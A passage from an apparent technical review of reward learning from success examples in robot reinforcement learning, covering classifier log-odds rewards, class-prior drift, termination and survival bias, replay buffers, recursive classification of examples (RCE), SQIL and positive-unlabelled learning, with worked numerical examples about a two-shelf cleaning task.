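Common adjustments to training, such as clipping the reward to a fixed range, break the result for log-odds. Clipping prevents extreme rewards. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, warns that −log(1−D) rises sharply as D approaches 1, so a classifier that is overconfident early in training can give enormous rewards to poor behaviour. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for language models that clips the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) both above and below. If the upper limit is 2 and η_k is 0.01, every state with a success probability above 0.074 earns exactly 2, so the agent has no reason to prefer a state where success is certain to one where it usually fails.

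Label smoothing has a similar effect. Zhu and Wang train their classifier towards 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0 to keep it from becoming too confident. The best possible output is then (0.9r + 0.1)/(r + 1). Smoothing shrinks the difference between a certain success and a half-success most when the agent rarely succeeds. At η_k = 0.01 their log-odds are 2.11 and 2.03, a difference of 0.08 instead of the 0.69 without smoothing. At η_k = 0.9 the difference is 0.55.

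The result also requires that ρ(s) stay the same while the agent improves. This is reasonable for the object near the edge of the shelf, because what happens to it depends on physics. It fails for the image in which the gripper hides half of the book, because a more skilled robot will more often have put the book in its slot. Suppose this image is equally common among the agent's successes and its failures. It then makes up the same share of the agent's states as of the success examples, whatever η_k is, so its ratio is 1 and its output is 0.5 in every round. A clear image of success has log-odds of −log η_k, which fall from 4.6 to 0.1 as η_k rises from 0.01 to 0.9, so it ends up with almost no more reward than the ambiguous image.

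An experiment by Tsao and colleagues comes close to testing this. In one simulated task, they deliberately added successful episodes to their classifier's set of failed ones, and the agent learned more slowly the more successes they added. If α is the share of successes in that set, no state's ratio can exceed 1/α, just as no ratio in the training loop can exceed 1/η_k. Many states occur in both successful and failed episodes, as the ambiguous image does, so the mixture probably blurs the reward. Training a success classifier on the agent's own unlabelled data produces the same mixture unintentionally, and the proportion of successes grows as the agent improves.

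### When episodes can end early

If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the term −log η_k affects its choices. Suppose an attempt stops when the gripper lets go of the object. The agent can let go at once, in a state that certainly solves the task, or it can first hold the object for ten steps in a state with ρ = 0.5. With log-odds as the reward, the ten extra steps add 10 × log(0.5/η_k) to the total, which is 39 when η_k is 0.01, 16 when it is 0.1, zero when it is 0.5 and −5.9 when it is 0.9. The agent therefore gets more reward by holding the object first early in training and by letting go at once later, although neither behaviour has become better or worse at solving the task.

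Early in training, the agent rarely reaches states with ρ = 0.5, and most of its steps earn negative reward. The average density ratio over the agent's own states is 1, and the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The average log-odds over these states are therefore at most log 1, or zero, and they equal zero only when the agent visits every state as often as that state appears among the examples. Until then, the average reward per step is negative, so the agent can avoid further negative reward by ending the episode.

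Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observed this in imitation learning in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the untrained agent, so log-odds are mostly negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode sooner instead of imitating the expert. They attribute this to implementations that implicitly assign zero reward after the episode ends. Whether ending early benefits the agent depends on the form of the reward. −log(1−D) is always positive, so every further step adds to the return, while log D is always negative, so every further step subtracts from it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*, respectively.

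Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate survival bias with three states. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both policies' moves, so the classifier's output for it is 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the other policy's, so its output is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so the output for that move is 0. With −log(1−D), the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The classifier correctly gives the backward move an output of 0, but the detour still has the higher total because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice.

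They also fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for everything, so that it carried no information and each step earned a constant reward of 0.69. They tested this in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to keep moving without falling. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A robot that collects reward for every step learns not to fall, which is much of the task in Hopper. Zhu and Wang used random noise as the reward, and their student's success rate peaked at 42% during training. It had started at about 26%, though that figure came from a different form of evaluation. Improvement during training is therefore weak evidence that the classifier's output contains useful information.

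*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixes this by giving a reward to the time after an episode ends. It adds a specially marked artificial state that repeats forever after the end, and the classifier learns to score this state from the demonstrations and the agent's episodes. If experts usually end an episode by reaching the goal and the agent rarely ends one at all, the artificial state gets a high reward. In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, an agent with the reward −log(1−D) and no such state failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly once the state was added.

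The correction has limits. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that a single artificial state can't distinguish endings that complete the task from endings that don't. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the correction also turns a task of limited length into one that never ends, and that the programmer has to modify the environment to add the artificial state. With a success classifier, the person would also have to say separately whether an episode should end when the drawer is open, because a photograph of an open drawer doesn't show that.

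The simplest solution is to give all episodes the same length. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000 steps for every episode of their simulated robot tasks, as in earlier imitation research. They did not fix the length for the small video games because doing so made performance significantly worse.

### Old states in the replay buffer

A replay buffer delays these changes because it still contains states from when the agent was worse. Suppose it holds 900 old episodes in which 5% of the states are successes and 100 new ones in which 80% are, all equally long. The class prior in the buffer is then

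0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125.

Even when success is certain, a classifier trained on the whole buffer outputs at most 0.89 (log-odds of 2.08), while one trained only on the new episodes outputs at most 0.56 (log-odds of 0.22). Both classifiers are correct about their own data, so the reward depends on how much history the programmer keeps. For the first classifier, any formula that uses η_k needs the buffer's value, 0.125, rather than the agent's current value, 0.80.

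The length of the delay depends on the size of the buffer. Zhu and Wang keep the latest four batches of 256 attempts each, so that the classifier doesn't overfit to a single batch. If the share of successes rose steadily by ten percentage points per batch, from 10% to 40%, 25% of the attempts in the buffer would be successes, which was the share one and a half batches earlier. A buffer that keeps every attempt falls further behind as training continues. If the share rose steadily from zero to 80% over training, the buffer would end with 40% successes.

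Some researchers want the delay. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes buffers of old data as a way to make the classifier's training data change less from round to round. Kostrikov and colleagues note that, strictly, one should weight each state-action pair in the buffer by how often it occurs under the current policy relative to how often it occurs in the buffer. They omitted these weights, which are hard to estimate and can make training erratic, and found the method worked well without them. Xu and Denil note that the class prior should rise as the policy improves and the buffer changes, although they keep it fixed in their PU loss.

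The share of examples in each batch also falls as the buffer grows if a program draws examples and agent states in proportion to how many it has stored. With 500 examples, growing the buffer from 1,000 to 100,000 agent states lowers all the odds by a factor of 100, in addition to any change in η_k. Tsao and colleagues compared drawing equally from their two sets with drawing in proportion to size. The average difference was small, but on three of seven tasks the agent learned well only with equal sampling.

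### Old rewards in the value function

Many learning algorithms also train a *value function*, a model that predicts the total reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards. For each stored step, its training target is the reward received plus its prediction for the next state, which is usually multiplied by a discount such as 0.99.

The constant −log η_k is harmless only if it has the same value in every reward. Suppose the program stores each reward when the agent earns it, and the classifier trains only on the newest episodes. When success is certain, the reward was 3.0 when η_k was 0.05 and is 0.22 now that η_k is 0.8. If the robot used the high shelf in the old episodes and the low shelf in the new ones, the stored rewards are 3.0 for the high shelf and 0.22 for the low one. The value function then learns a higher value for the high shelf only because its rewards were stored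 earlier, even though both shelves solve the task equally well.

Kostrikov and colleagues avoid using old rewards by recomputing the reward with the latest classifier each time they draw a step from the buffer. Their experiments don't compare this with storing rewards, so they don't show how much damage old rewards do. Even with recomputed rewards, the value function's predictions are still out of date. In a task that never ends, with a discount of 0.99, a constant reward c adds 100c to every value. If c falls from 3.0 to 0.22, all values should fall by about 277. One update of every state removes 1% of the remaining error, because each target still includes the old prediction for the next state. Halving the error takes 69 such updates.

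Values that are too high harm the agent's choices only if some are further off than others. This happens because the algorithm updates some states more often, so the values of rarely drawn states stay too high for longer. The agent may then return to states that look good only because their values are out of date. Zhu and Wang's algorithm avoids this problem because it has no value function. It scores each batch of attempts once, with the classifier from before that batch, and uses those rewards to update the policy on that batch.

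### Drift in real training runs

The few measurements of how the reward drifts come from imitation learning. In a task where a simulated arm had to lift an object, Xu and Denil recorded how often a GAIL classifier called states successes as training went on. It kept classifying the demonstrations it had trained on as successes, but did so less and less often for held-out demonstrations. Xu and Denil attribute the fall to overfitting. The class prior alone can't explain it, since the formula gives the same output for both sets. But a rising class prior makes overfitting easier to see. The log-odds for a state that is certain to be a success fall from 4.6 at η_k = 0.01 to 0.11 at η_k = 0.9, so a much smaller error pushes the output below the threshold of 0.5.

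*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports an experiment on AMP, which uses a classifier to train simulated characters to move naturally. At several points in training, the experimenters stopped updating the policy but kept training the classifier. The classifier's scores for the policy's movements quickly fell to zero. Because the policy was fixed, q_k and η_k were too, so the drop must have come from the classifier. Some of the drift in ordinary training therefore occurs because the classifier has not finished fitting the data it already has.

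Zhu and Wang tracked accuracy, the share of states that the classifier assigns to the correct source. If every state is clearly a success or a failure, an ideal success classifier assigns all success examples and all of the agent's failures correctly, but all of the agent's successes wrongly. With balanced batches, its accuracy should be 1 − η_k/2, which falls from 0.995 at η_k = 0.01 to 0.55 at η_k = 0.9.

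One of Zhu and Wang's early classifiers reached an accuracy of nearly 0.998 within a few rounds, while the student's success rate stayed at about 25%. Even if only a tenth of the student's states had been successes, a classifier that relied on success alone could not have exceeded 0.95. This comparison is loose because their positive data covered the teacher's whole episodes, not just solved states. Still, the classifier was probably relying on some other difference between teacher and student, and they suspect it was the actions, which were also part of the input. A later version without actions had an accuracy of about 0.78, but the success rate remained at 26%. With the same classifier set-up and larger policy updates, the success rate reached 69% after 150 rounds.

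## Why can one success state earn more reward than another?

A person's success examples rarely contain the different success states in the same proportions as the agent's own successes, so two states that solve the task equally well earn different rewards. The agent changes its behaviour in response, which changes the rewards in the next round.

### The two shelves over several rounds

In the cleaning task, 80% of the success examples show the high shelf, but the agent initially uses that shelf for 20% of the objects it puts away. To model how the agent reacts to its reward, suppose the learning algorithm multiplies each shelf's share by the square root of its density ratio, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. This represents a moderate policy update. Suppose also that the classifier is ideal and is retrained on only the newest states.

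| Round | Agent's use, high / low | Density ratio, high / low | Log-odds reward, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 80% | 4 / 0.25 | 1.39 / −1.39 |
| 2 | 50% / 50% | 1.6 / 0.4 | 0.47 / −0.92 |
| 3 | 67% / 33% | 1.2 / 0.6 | 0.18 / −0.51 |
| 4 | 74% / 26% | 1.08 / 0.77 | 0.08 / −0.27 |
| 5 | 77% / 23% | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.04 / −0.14 |
| Limit | 80% / 20% | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The agent earns more reward on the shelf that it uses less often than the person does. The rewards are equal only when the agent uses the shelves in the same proportions as the person. If both shelves are equally easy to reach, the agent puts away exactly as many objects at the end as in round 1.

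If the programmer instead froze the classifier after training it on the states from round 1, the high shelf would keep giving a reward of 1.39 and the low shelf −1.39, and the agent would end up using only the high shelf.

Large policy updates can prevent the shares from settling. If the algorithm squares the density ratio instead of taking its root, the high shelf's share alternates between 20% and 98% indefinitely. A replay buffer dampens this oscillation. Suppose the agent switches completely to whichever shelf gives more reward, but the classifier trains on all states since round 1. After three rounds on the high shelf alone, the buffer contains 80% high-shelf states (the average of 20%, 100%, 100% and 100%), and both ratios equal 1. The buffer then matches the examples, although none of the policies that filled it did.

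*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) uses this deliberately for exploration. Its algorithm alternates between fitting a density model and training a policy on the updated reward. The reward is high for states that are common in a target distribution and that the agent has not yet visited. The algorithm returns all the policies it has trained, because they match the target only in aggregate. Deploying just the latest policy may therefore produce a robot that uses only one shelf.

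### Successes missing from the examples

Suppose there is also a middle shelf, which solves the task just as well but which the person never uses. Its density among the examples is zero, so its ratio is zero no matter how often the agent goes there, whereas the low shelf's ratio rises when the agent goes there less. An ideal classifier gives the middle shelf the same output as it gives an object on the floor. If the reward is the log-odds, it is minus infinity for both, or in practice the lower limit the programmer has set.

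A type of success can be missing from the examples by chance. If the person uses the middle shelf for 1% of objects and supplies 200 random examples, the probability that none of them shows an object on the middle shelf is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%.

A real network may still give a missing type a good score if that type resembles the examples. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm had to reach a red object whose size changed at random in every episode. The agent couldn't change the size, so it could never reproduce any of the example images, but it still learned the task. In *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to close a drawer that stood in one of five places, then moved the drawer. The agent did best at the five original places and worst when the drawer stood outside their range.

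Retraining weakens this generalisation. Each visit to the middle shelf adds a state with label 0, and no success example shows that shelf, so a flexible classifier scores it lower the more the agent uses it. A person who notices this can fix it by adding the missing example. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this practice in human-in-the-loop training, where people add examples to correct the success classifier's errors.

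### Recursive classification of examples

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains one classifier, C(s,a), to predict from a state and an action whether the task will be solved later. It has no separate reward classifier.

"Later" here means a time step drawn at random from the present onward, where the step Δ steps ahead has probability (1−γ)γ^Δ. The discount γ is 0.99 in most of the RCE experiments, so the present step has a probability of 1% and the drawn step is 99 steps ahead on average. F(s,a) is the probability that the task is solved at the drawn step if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. RCE is meant to make the classifier's odds equal to F(s,a).

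This would be ordinary classification if the positives were state-action pairs that led to success, weighted by how common such pairs are, and the other class were all stored pairs. But the person supplies only final states, so the derivation removes the need for those positives in three steps.

1. Rewrite the goal so that it needs only stored pairs. Training should then maximise the average of F(s,a) log C(s,a) + log(1−C(s,a)) over the replay buffer.
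2. Split F into success now and success later: F(s,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ × (average of F at the next state and action). For the second term, substitute the classifier's own odds at the next step, w = C(s′,a′)/(1−C(s′,a′)). Using a model's current prediction as part of its training target is called *bootstrapping*, and value functions learn in the same way.
3. Replace the unknown ρ(s) in the first term by the success examples. This step uses Bayes' rule and requires the person's states, p_U, to have the same distribution as the stored transitions.

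In the resulting algorithm, each success example has label 1 and weight 1−γ, and each stored pair has label γw/(1+γw) and weight 1+γw. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the classifier's output C is 0.2 at the next step, then w is 0.25, and the stored pair has a label of about 0.20 and a weight of about 1.25, while a success example has a weight of 0.01. The label of 1 raises C at the success examples, which raises w for the states just before them, and the effect spreads backwards through the episode. The policy learns to choose actions with a high C, and the program adds the policy's new episodes to the buffer.

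Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, when there are few enough states to list in a table, the expected updates are equivalent to those of a standard algorithm with the reward (1−γ)ρ(s). Unlike a log-odds reward, this reward favours a policy that spends 80 of 100 steps in a state that is certainly a success over one that spends all 100 in a state with ρ = 0.5.

The proof holds only if p_U matches the stored data, as VICE also requires. If they don't match, the reward inside RCE is proportional to the density ratio, and when the agent's split between the high and low shelves is 20:80, the high shelf again earns 16 times as much reward as the low one. Removing the separate classifier moves the ratio into the value estimate, where it is harder to inspect.

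### A factor that drops out of the published loss

Step 3 of the derivation puts a factor p_U(success), the person's base rate, in front of the success-example term. The factor is still there in the last line of the derivation in the appendix, but it is missing from the loss in the main text and from the algorithm, even though the appendix presents that last line as the same loss. Eysenbach and colleagues are right that the method needs no estimate of how often success follows a stored pair, because that quantity cancels in step 1, but the base rate is a different quantity and does not cancel.

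Without the factor, the reward inside the method becomes (1−γ)ρ(s)/p_U(success). The recursion is linear, so every value grows by the same factor, and the odds converge to F(s,a)/p_U(success). Under RCE's assumption the person's states are distributed like the agent's, which makes the base rate equal to the class prior η_k. The ideal output is therefore

C(s,a) = F(s,a) / (F(s,a) + η_k),

the formula for an ordinary success classifier with future success in place of present success. The ceiling is again 1/(1 + η_k), which lies above 0.5 unless every state is a success.

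Omitting the factor leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so it should hardly affect which policy is best in a given round. It does matter to anyone who reads the odds as a probability. With the factor, an ideal classifier never outputs more than 0.5, and Eysenbach and colleagues expected this of theirs. When they limited the output to at most 0.5, they noticed no change in performance. Under the published loss, this limit rules out some correct outputs, so their result suggests that performance depends little on the scale.

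They also acknowledge that RCE's predictions are poorly calibrated even when its policies work well, and compare this to the known miscalibration of value functions. The missing factor would put the odds on the wrong scale even if training were perfect, but it is unknown how much of the observed miscalibration comes from this factor.

### Assuming the worst about the person

Instead of assuming a particular p_U, an agent can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. For example, Anna, Ben and Clara supply identical photographs for different reasons: Anna finds both shelves equally good, Ben's objects often fall off the low shelf, and Clara's nearly always do. The table gives each person's own success rate and the rate an agent would achieve if that person's success probabilities were the true ones.

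| | Person's base rate | Agent using the shelves 20:80 | Agent using the shelves 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Clara | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

At 20:80, the agent does as well as Anna and Clara but reaches only 64% of Ben's success rate. At 80:20, it does at least as well as each of them.

Among all people with a base rate of 0.5, Ben is the worst case for the agent at 20:80. The agent's success rate is lower with Clara only because her base rate is lower. Eysenbach and colleagues treat the base rate as a constant and show that the least favourable p_U(s) is then proportional to √(p₊(s)q(s)), where q is the distribution of states the agent will visit. Here the root is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for both shelves, so the worst-case person divides their time equally, as Ben does. Substituting this p_U gives the lowest success rate the agent can have at a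 given base rate:

p_U(success) × (∫ √(p₊(s)q(s)) ds)² = p_U(success) × (1 − H²/2)²,

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between p₊ and q. In the example H² is 0.4, and 0.5 × 0.8² gives Ben's 0.32. The lemma in the paper states the value as 1 − H²/2, without the square or the base rate, but the same policy maximises both expressions, namely the one with the smallest H².

The proof allows success probabilities above 1. With a base rate of 0.8, the worst-case person would need a success probability of 1.28 on the high shelf, which is impossible, so the guarantee can assume a worse case than any that could really occur.

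### Does RCE end up there by itself?

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a simple 2D navigation task with two groups of success examples, one closer to the agent than the other. With a fixed set of transitions spread uniformly over the plane, RCE learned a policy that went straight to the closer group. When they repeatedly collected new transitions with the current policy, the final policy visited both groups.

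The two-shelf example suggests that one success state can earn more reward than another because the agent has visited it less often. With uniform data, the agent's visits don't affect the ratio, and the discount favours the shorter trip. With new data from the agent, the closer group becomes common among the stored states, and its ratio falls until the longer trip yields more discounted reward. Eysenbach and colleagues give the same explanation as a hypothesis and call the experiment preliminary.

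They support it with two lemmas about *fixed points*, policies that the procedure leaves unchanged. If the agent's states are distributed exactly like the success examples, the ratio is 1 everywhere. The data then imply that all states are equally good, so every policy is optimal, including the current one, and RCE leaves it unchanged. The second lemma assumes that some policy matches the examples in this way and concludes that the worst-case solution is a fixed point. The first allows the agent to visit every state c times as often as that state occurs among the examples, for some c up to 1, but both distributions must sum to 1, so c can only be 1 and the two lemmas amount to the same thing.

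Eysenbach and colleagues call their own result "quite weak". An agent that matched the examples exactly would have to spend every time step in a solved state, which is impossible if it starts each episode with a closed drawer. The lemmas also don't show that training will reach the fixed point. Since every policy is equally good there, the agent has no incentive to return after a small disturbance until the data have changed. In the shelf example, moderate updates converged to the fixed point, but large ones oscillated around it indefinitely.

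### What the experiments found

The main experiments used seven simulated tasks in which the agent received object positions instead of images. In five, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push or lift a puck, close a box, or move an object between bins. In the other two, a robot hand had to open a door or hammer in a nail. Each task came with 200 success examples. The baselines were VICE, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC), ORIL and PURL (two methods that learn a reward from positive and unlabelled data), frozen versions of some of these, and SQIL. SQIL is an imitation method that trains no reward model and gives a reward of 1 to every success example and 0 to every state the agent visits.

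RCE outperformed the other methods on all seven tasks. None of the others made progress on bin picking or hammering. SQIL came closest, with progress on the two easiest tasks. On three further tasks with camera images, all methods learned something about reaching for an object, but only RCE made progress on clearing an object off a table. Every method failed on image versions of the seven main tasks.

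RCE did about as well with 20 success examples on the pushing task, and with one on the drawer task, as it did with more. It failed when Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with states from whole expert demonstrations, which include many states where the task is unsolved.

These experiments show that RCE can learn difficult tasks from examples, but they show little about whether it treats different kinds of success equally, because the score was usually a distance, such as how far the drawer had moved, and nobody recorded which kinds of success the agent reached.

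The ranking of the methods is also in doubt. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) found that SQIL almost always outperformed RCE, and noted that this conflicts with the original results. The treatment of SQIL is a more plausible cause than their version of RCE, because the original RCE code did no better in their tests. Eysenbach and colleagues gave RCE targets that use the state ten steps ahead as well as the next state, which greatly improved it on two of the three tasks where they tested the change, but they ran SQIL without such targets. Ablett and colleagues used multi-step targets for all methods on the tasks they took from the RCE work. They also changed SQIL's reward for the agent's states from 0 to −1, which helped.

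SQIL trains no classifier, but its reward also depends on the density ratio. As Ablett and colleagues explain, its effective reward for a state is the average label of that state, which is the probability that the state came from the examples. With balanced batches, this equals the ideal D(s). When the agent's visits split 20:80 between the high and low shelves, SQIL gives a reward of 0.8 for the high shelf and 0.2 for the low one.

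### Later work on learning from examples

Ablett and colleagues added short auxiliary tasks such as reaching, grasping and lifting, each with its own examples, so that the agent would explore more. In the harder simulated tasks, this led the value function to rate some unsolved states above the success examples, and the agent went to those states. In one case it held both blocks at once, and in another it almost inserted the wrong block. A penalty on values above the average value of the examples prevented this. With 50 examples per task, a real arm then learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while plain SQIL learned neither. RCE's labels never exceed 1, so it can't give an unsolved state a higher target than a success example, but SQIL usually did better than RCE even without the penalty.

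Hatch and colleagues treat the frequency of examples as part of the reward's definition. They assume that a state's reward is proportional to p₊(s) divided by the state's density in the stored data, and they say that a person who collects examples in an arbitrary way is "implicitly defining a reward function". On this view, someone who provides 160 photographs of the high shelf and 40 of the low one has declared the high shelf better, even if they didn't mean to. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new data, so the denominator at least stays constant.

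Their method learns how probable each success example is as a future state, and chooses actions that make the examples probable. In theory, it scores an action by taking the ratio of each example's probability after that action to its probability in the stored data, then averaging these ratios over the examples. In all but one experiment, however, they averaged the logarithms of the ratios. The density of the stored data then adds the same amount to every action's score, so it no longer affects which action is chosen. But an average of logarithms falls steeply if even one example becomes very improbable, so the agent again has a reason to keep all kinds of success reachable. The method matched or outperformed ORIL and PURL on six simulated tasks. When the task was to push a block using camera images, it did as well with one success example as with 200, whereas ORIL got worse with fewer examples.

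Several robot-learning methods from 2026 instead learn from attempts whose outcomes are known. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) defines the reward at each moment as the probability of eventual success, given the attempt so far. It learns this from one success-or-failure label per attempt and passes the information backwards by bootstrapping, much as RCE does. Because the data include failures, the robot's preference for one shelf doesn't distort the estimate. *DiVeR* (2026) trains a classifier to separate successful from failed attempts. Its final version weights the training data unequally, so the paper uses the score only to rank candidate actions, not as an exact density ratio, and the same caution would suit RCE's outputs.

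Tsao and colleagues also label outcomes, and they keep adding the agent's own successes to the positive set. If the agent discovers the middle shelf, that shelf becomes a positive. If objects stay put on both of the other shelves, those shelves appear only in successful attempts, and both earn the highest reward the program allows. They compared this method with a version whose positives came only from a pretrained policy's first attempts. Updating the positives worked better on simulated kitchen tasks, and they consider it necessary for good performance. On two simpler tasks, where the agent started from scratch and had 200 demonstrations, the updated method did no better than standard GAIL with fixed positives. They suggest this is because an agent that starts with no successes gives both classifiers nearly the same data.

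### When spreading over success types is worth having

Matching the examples makes sense if their proportions are part of the task. A person who wants four fifths of the objects on the high shelf, perhaps because the low one is small, can convey this by having four fifths of the photographs show the high shelf. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that spreading also protects against mistakes in the examples, because an agent that reaches many kinds of success will still succeed if some examples turn out to be mislabelled. If all the high-shelf photographs were wrong, an agent that used only the high shelf would always fail, while one that split the objects 80:20 would still be right a fifth of the time.

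In most robot tasks, though, all successes are equally good, and the proportions in the examples reflect the person's height or where they stood with the camera. Matching those proportions then distorts the goal and can lower the success rate. Suppose both shelves are equally good, but the robot drops half the objects it lifts towards the high shelf and none of those it puts on the low one. It would succeed every time if it used only the low shelf. But the policy whose final states, counted once per attempt, are closest to the 80:20 examples in Hellinger distance tries the high shelf two times out of three and succeeds in only 67% of attempts.

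The person can reduce this shortfall by choosing examples to suit the robot. With equal numbers of photographs of each shelf, the same calculation gives 83%, and with photographs of only the low shelf it gives 100%. But the high shelf is then a missing type of success, so the robot will earn no reward for using it, even when the low shelf is full.

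## Can the success probability be recovered?

If the success examples are distributed like the agent's own successes, the density ratio equals ρ(s)/η_k, so multiplying it by the class prior η_k gives the success probability ρ(s). Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning builds this multiplication into the classifier's training. It needs the class prior, which the training loop doesn't supply, so the programmer has to guess or estimate a value, η̂.

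### A loss without labelled failures

Imagine that somebody had sorted the agent's states, and let q₋(s) be the density of the failures among them. The classifier could then minimise its average loss on sorted data, which statisticians call its *risk*:

R(D) = −η_k ∫ p₊(s) log D(s) ds − (1 − η_k) ∫ q₋(s) log(1 − D(s)) ds.

Nobody has a sample from q₋. But the agent's states are a mixture of successes and failures, q_k = η_k p₊ + (1 − η_k) q₋, so (1 − η_k) q₋ = q_k − η_k p₊. Substituting this into the risk, with η̂ in place of the unknown η_k, gives the PU risk:

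R_PU(D) = −η̂ ∫ p₊ log D ds − ∫ q_k log(1 − D) ds + η̂ ∫ p₊ log(1 − D) ds.

The middle term penalises high outputs on all of the agent's states, including its successes. The last term subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on successes, estimated from the person's examples. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) describes the estimate as unbiased, meaning that with the right prior it is correct on average over many samples.

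To find the best output, minimise one state at a time, as for the ordinary classifier. The penalty at state s is

−η̂ p₊(s) log D − (q_k(s) − η̂ p₊(s)) log(1 − D).

If q_k(s) is larger than η̂ p₊(s), both weights are positive, and the minimum is at D = η̂ p₊(s)/q_k(s) = η̂ r_k(s). Otherwise, the penalty keeps falling as D approaches 1. The two cases together give

D(s) = min(1, η̂ r_k(s)) = min(1, (η̂/η_k) ρ(s)),

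where the last step assumes that the examples match the agent's successes. When η̂ = η_k, the output is the success probability itself.

With the 1,000 success examples and 1,000 agent states, half of them successes, an ordinary classifier could give an open drawer a score of at most 0.667. With η̂ = 0.5, the agent's 500 open drawers still count as 500 failures, but the success examples reduce that count by 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, to zero, so an open drawer scores 1.

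The designer can then use D directly as the reward, and an episode's total reward is the expected number of solved steps. Policy A, which spends 80 of 100 steps in a state that is certainly a success, earns 80 in every round. Policy B, which spends all 100 steps in a state with ρ = 0.5, earns 50. With an ordinary classifier's output as the reward, B earned more than A early in training.

Even the correct class prior doesn't recover the success probability if the examples contain a different mix of successes from the agent's own data. Suppose the high shelf appears in 80% of the examples and 2% of the agent's states, and the low shelf in 20% and 8%. The ratios are then 40 and 2.5. With the true class prior of 0.1, the classifier outputs 1 for the high shelf (0.1 × 40 = 4, capped at 1) and 0.25 for the low one, although both shelves solve the task. The mixture equation also gives an impossible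 negative share of failures for the high shelf, 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.06.

### Why the loss can fall without limit

With finite data, a flexible network can make the PU risk arbitrarily low by memorising the success examples, because the risk contains a subtracted term. Two camera images are almost never identical, so the network can learn to recognise each example individually, and training on the agent's states then does not lower its output on those images. The examples' average contribution to the loss is η̂ × [−log D + log(1 − D)], which has no lower limit. For η̂ = 0.5, it is −1.1 at an output D of 0.9, −2.3 at 0.99 and −4.6 at 0.9999. Meanwhile, the network can give all of the agent's states, including successes, an output near 0.

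Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the overfitting with a small network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. Its training loss fell below zero. On test data, it at first did better than a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but it ended up doing worse. It overfitted even though they used a loss with an upper limit, which kept the total from falling forever. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) also warns that the estimated penalty on failures can go far below zero, although the true penalty cannot.

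The correction by Kiryo and colleagues uses this fact. They replace the estimated penalty on failures by zero whenever it is negative:

R̃(D) = −η̂ ∫ p₊ log D ds + max{0, −∫ q_k log(1 − D) ds + η̂ ∫ p₊ log(1 − D) ds}.

The algorithm trains in small batches and checks the penalty on each one. If the penalty has fallen below zero, or below a small tolerance −β, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, which raises the penalty and undoes some of the overfitting. On four datasets of images, text and numerical features, the uncorrected method overfitted and the corrected one did not. With 1,000 labelled positives, the corrected method also beat ordinary training with a few hundred labelled negatives on three datasets and was about equal on the fourth.

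### What a wrong prior does

A programmer who keeps η̂ at 0.5 throughout training will be wrong in nearly every round. The table gives the ideal outputs.

| True share η_k | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.05 | Output is 1 when ρ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.03 | never |

When one state in a hundred is a success, the classifier gives every state with a success probability above 0.02 the same score as a certain success. Policy B then earns 100 and policy A earns 80, so the agent prefers the worse policy, as it did without any correction. The limit at 1 removes the difference between a certain success and a half-success. An ordinary classifier gives the certain success a slightly higher output, and its log-odds for the two differ by 0.69.

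When nine states in ten are successes, a state that is certain to be a success scores 0.56. This error is less harmful if D is the reward, because it multiplies all rewards by the same factor. A receives 44 and B receives 28, so they are still ranked correctly. A prior that is too low is therefore safer than one that is too high for this reward, but not for a program that applies a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, no state passes once η̂ is less than half of η_k.

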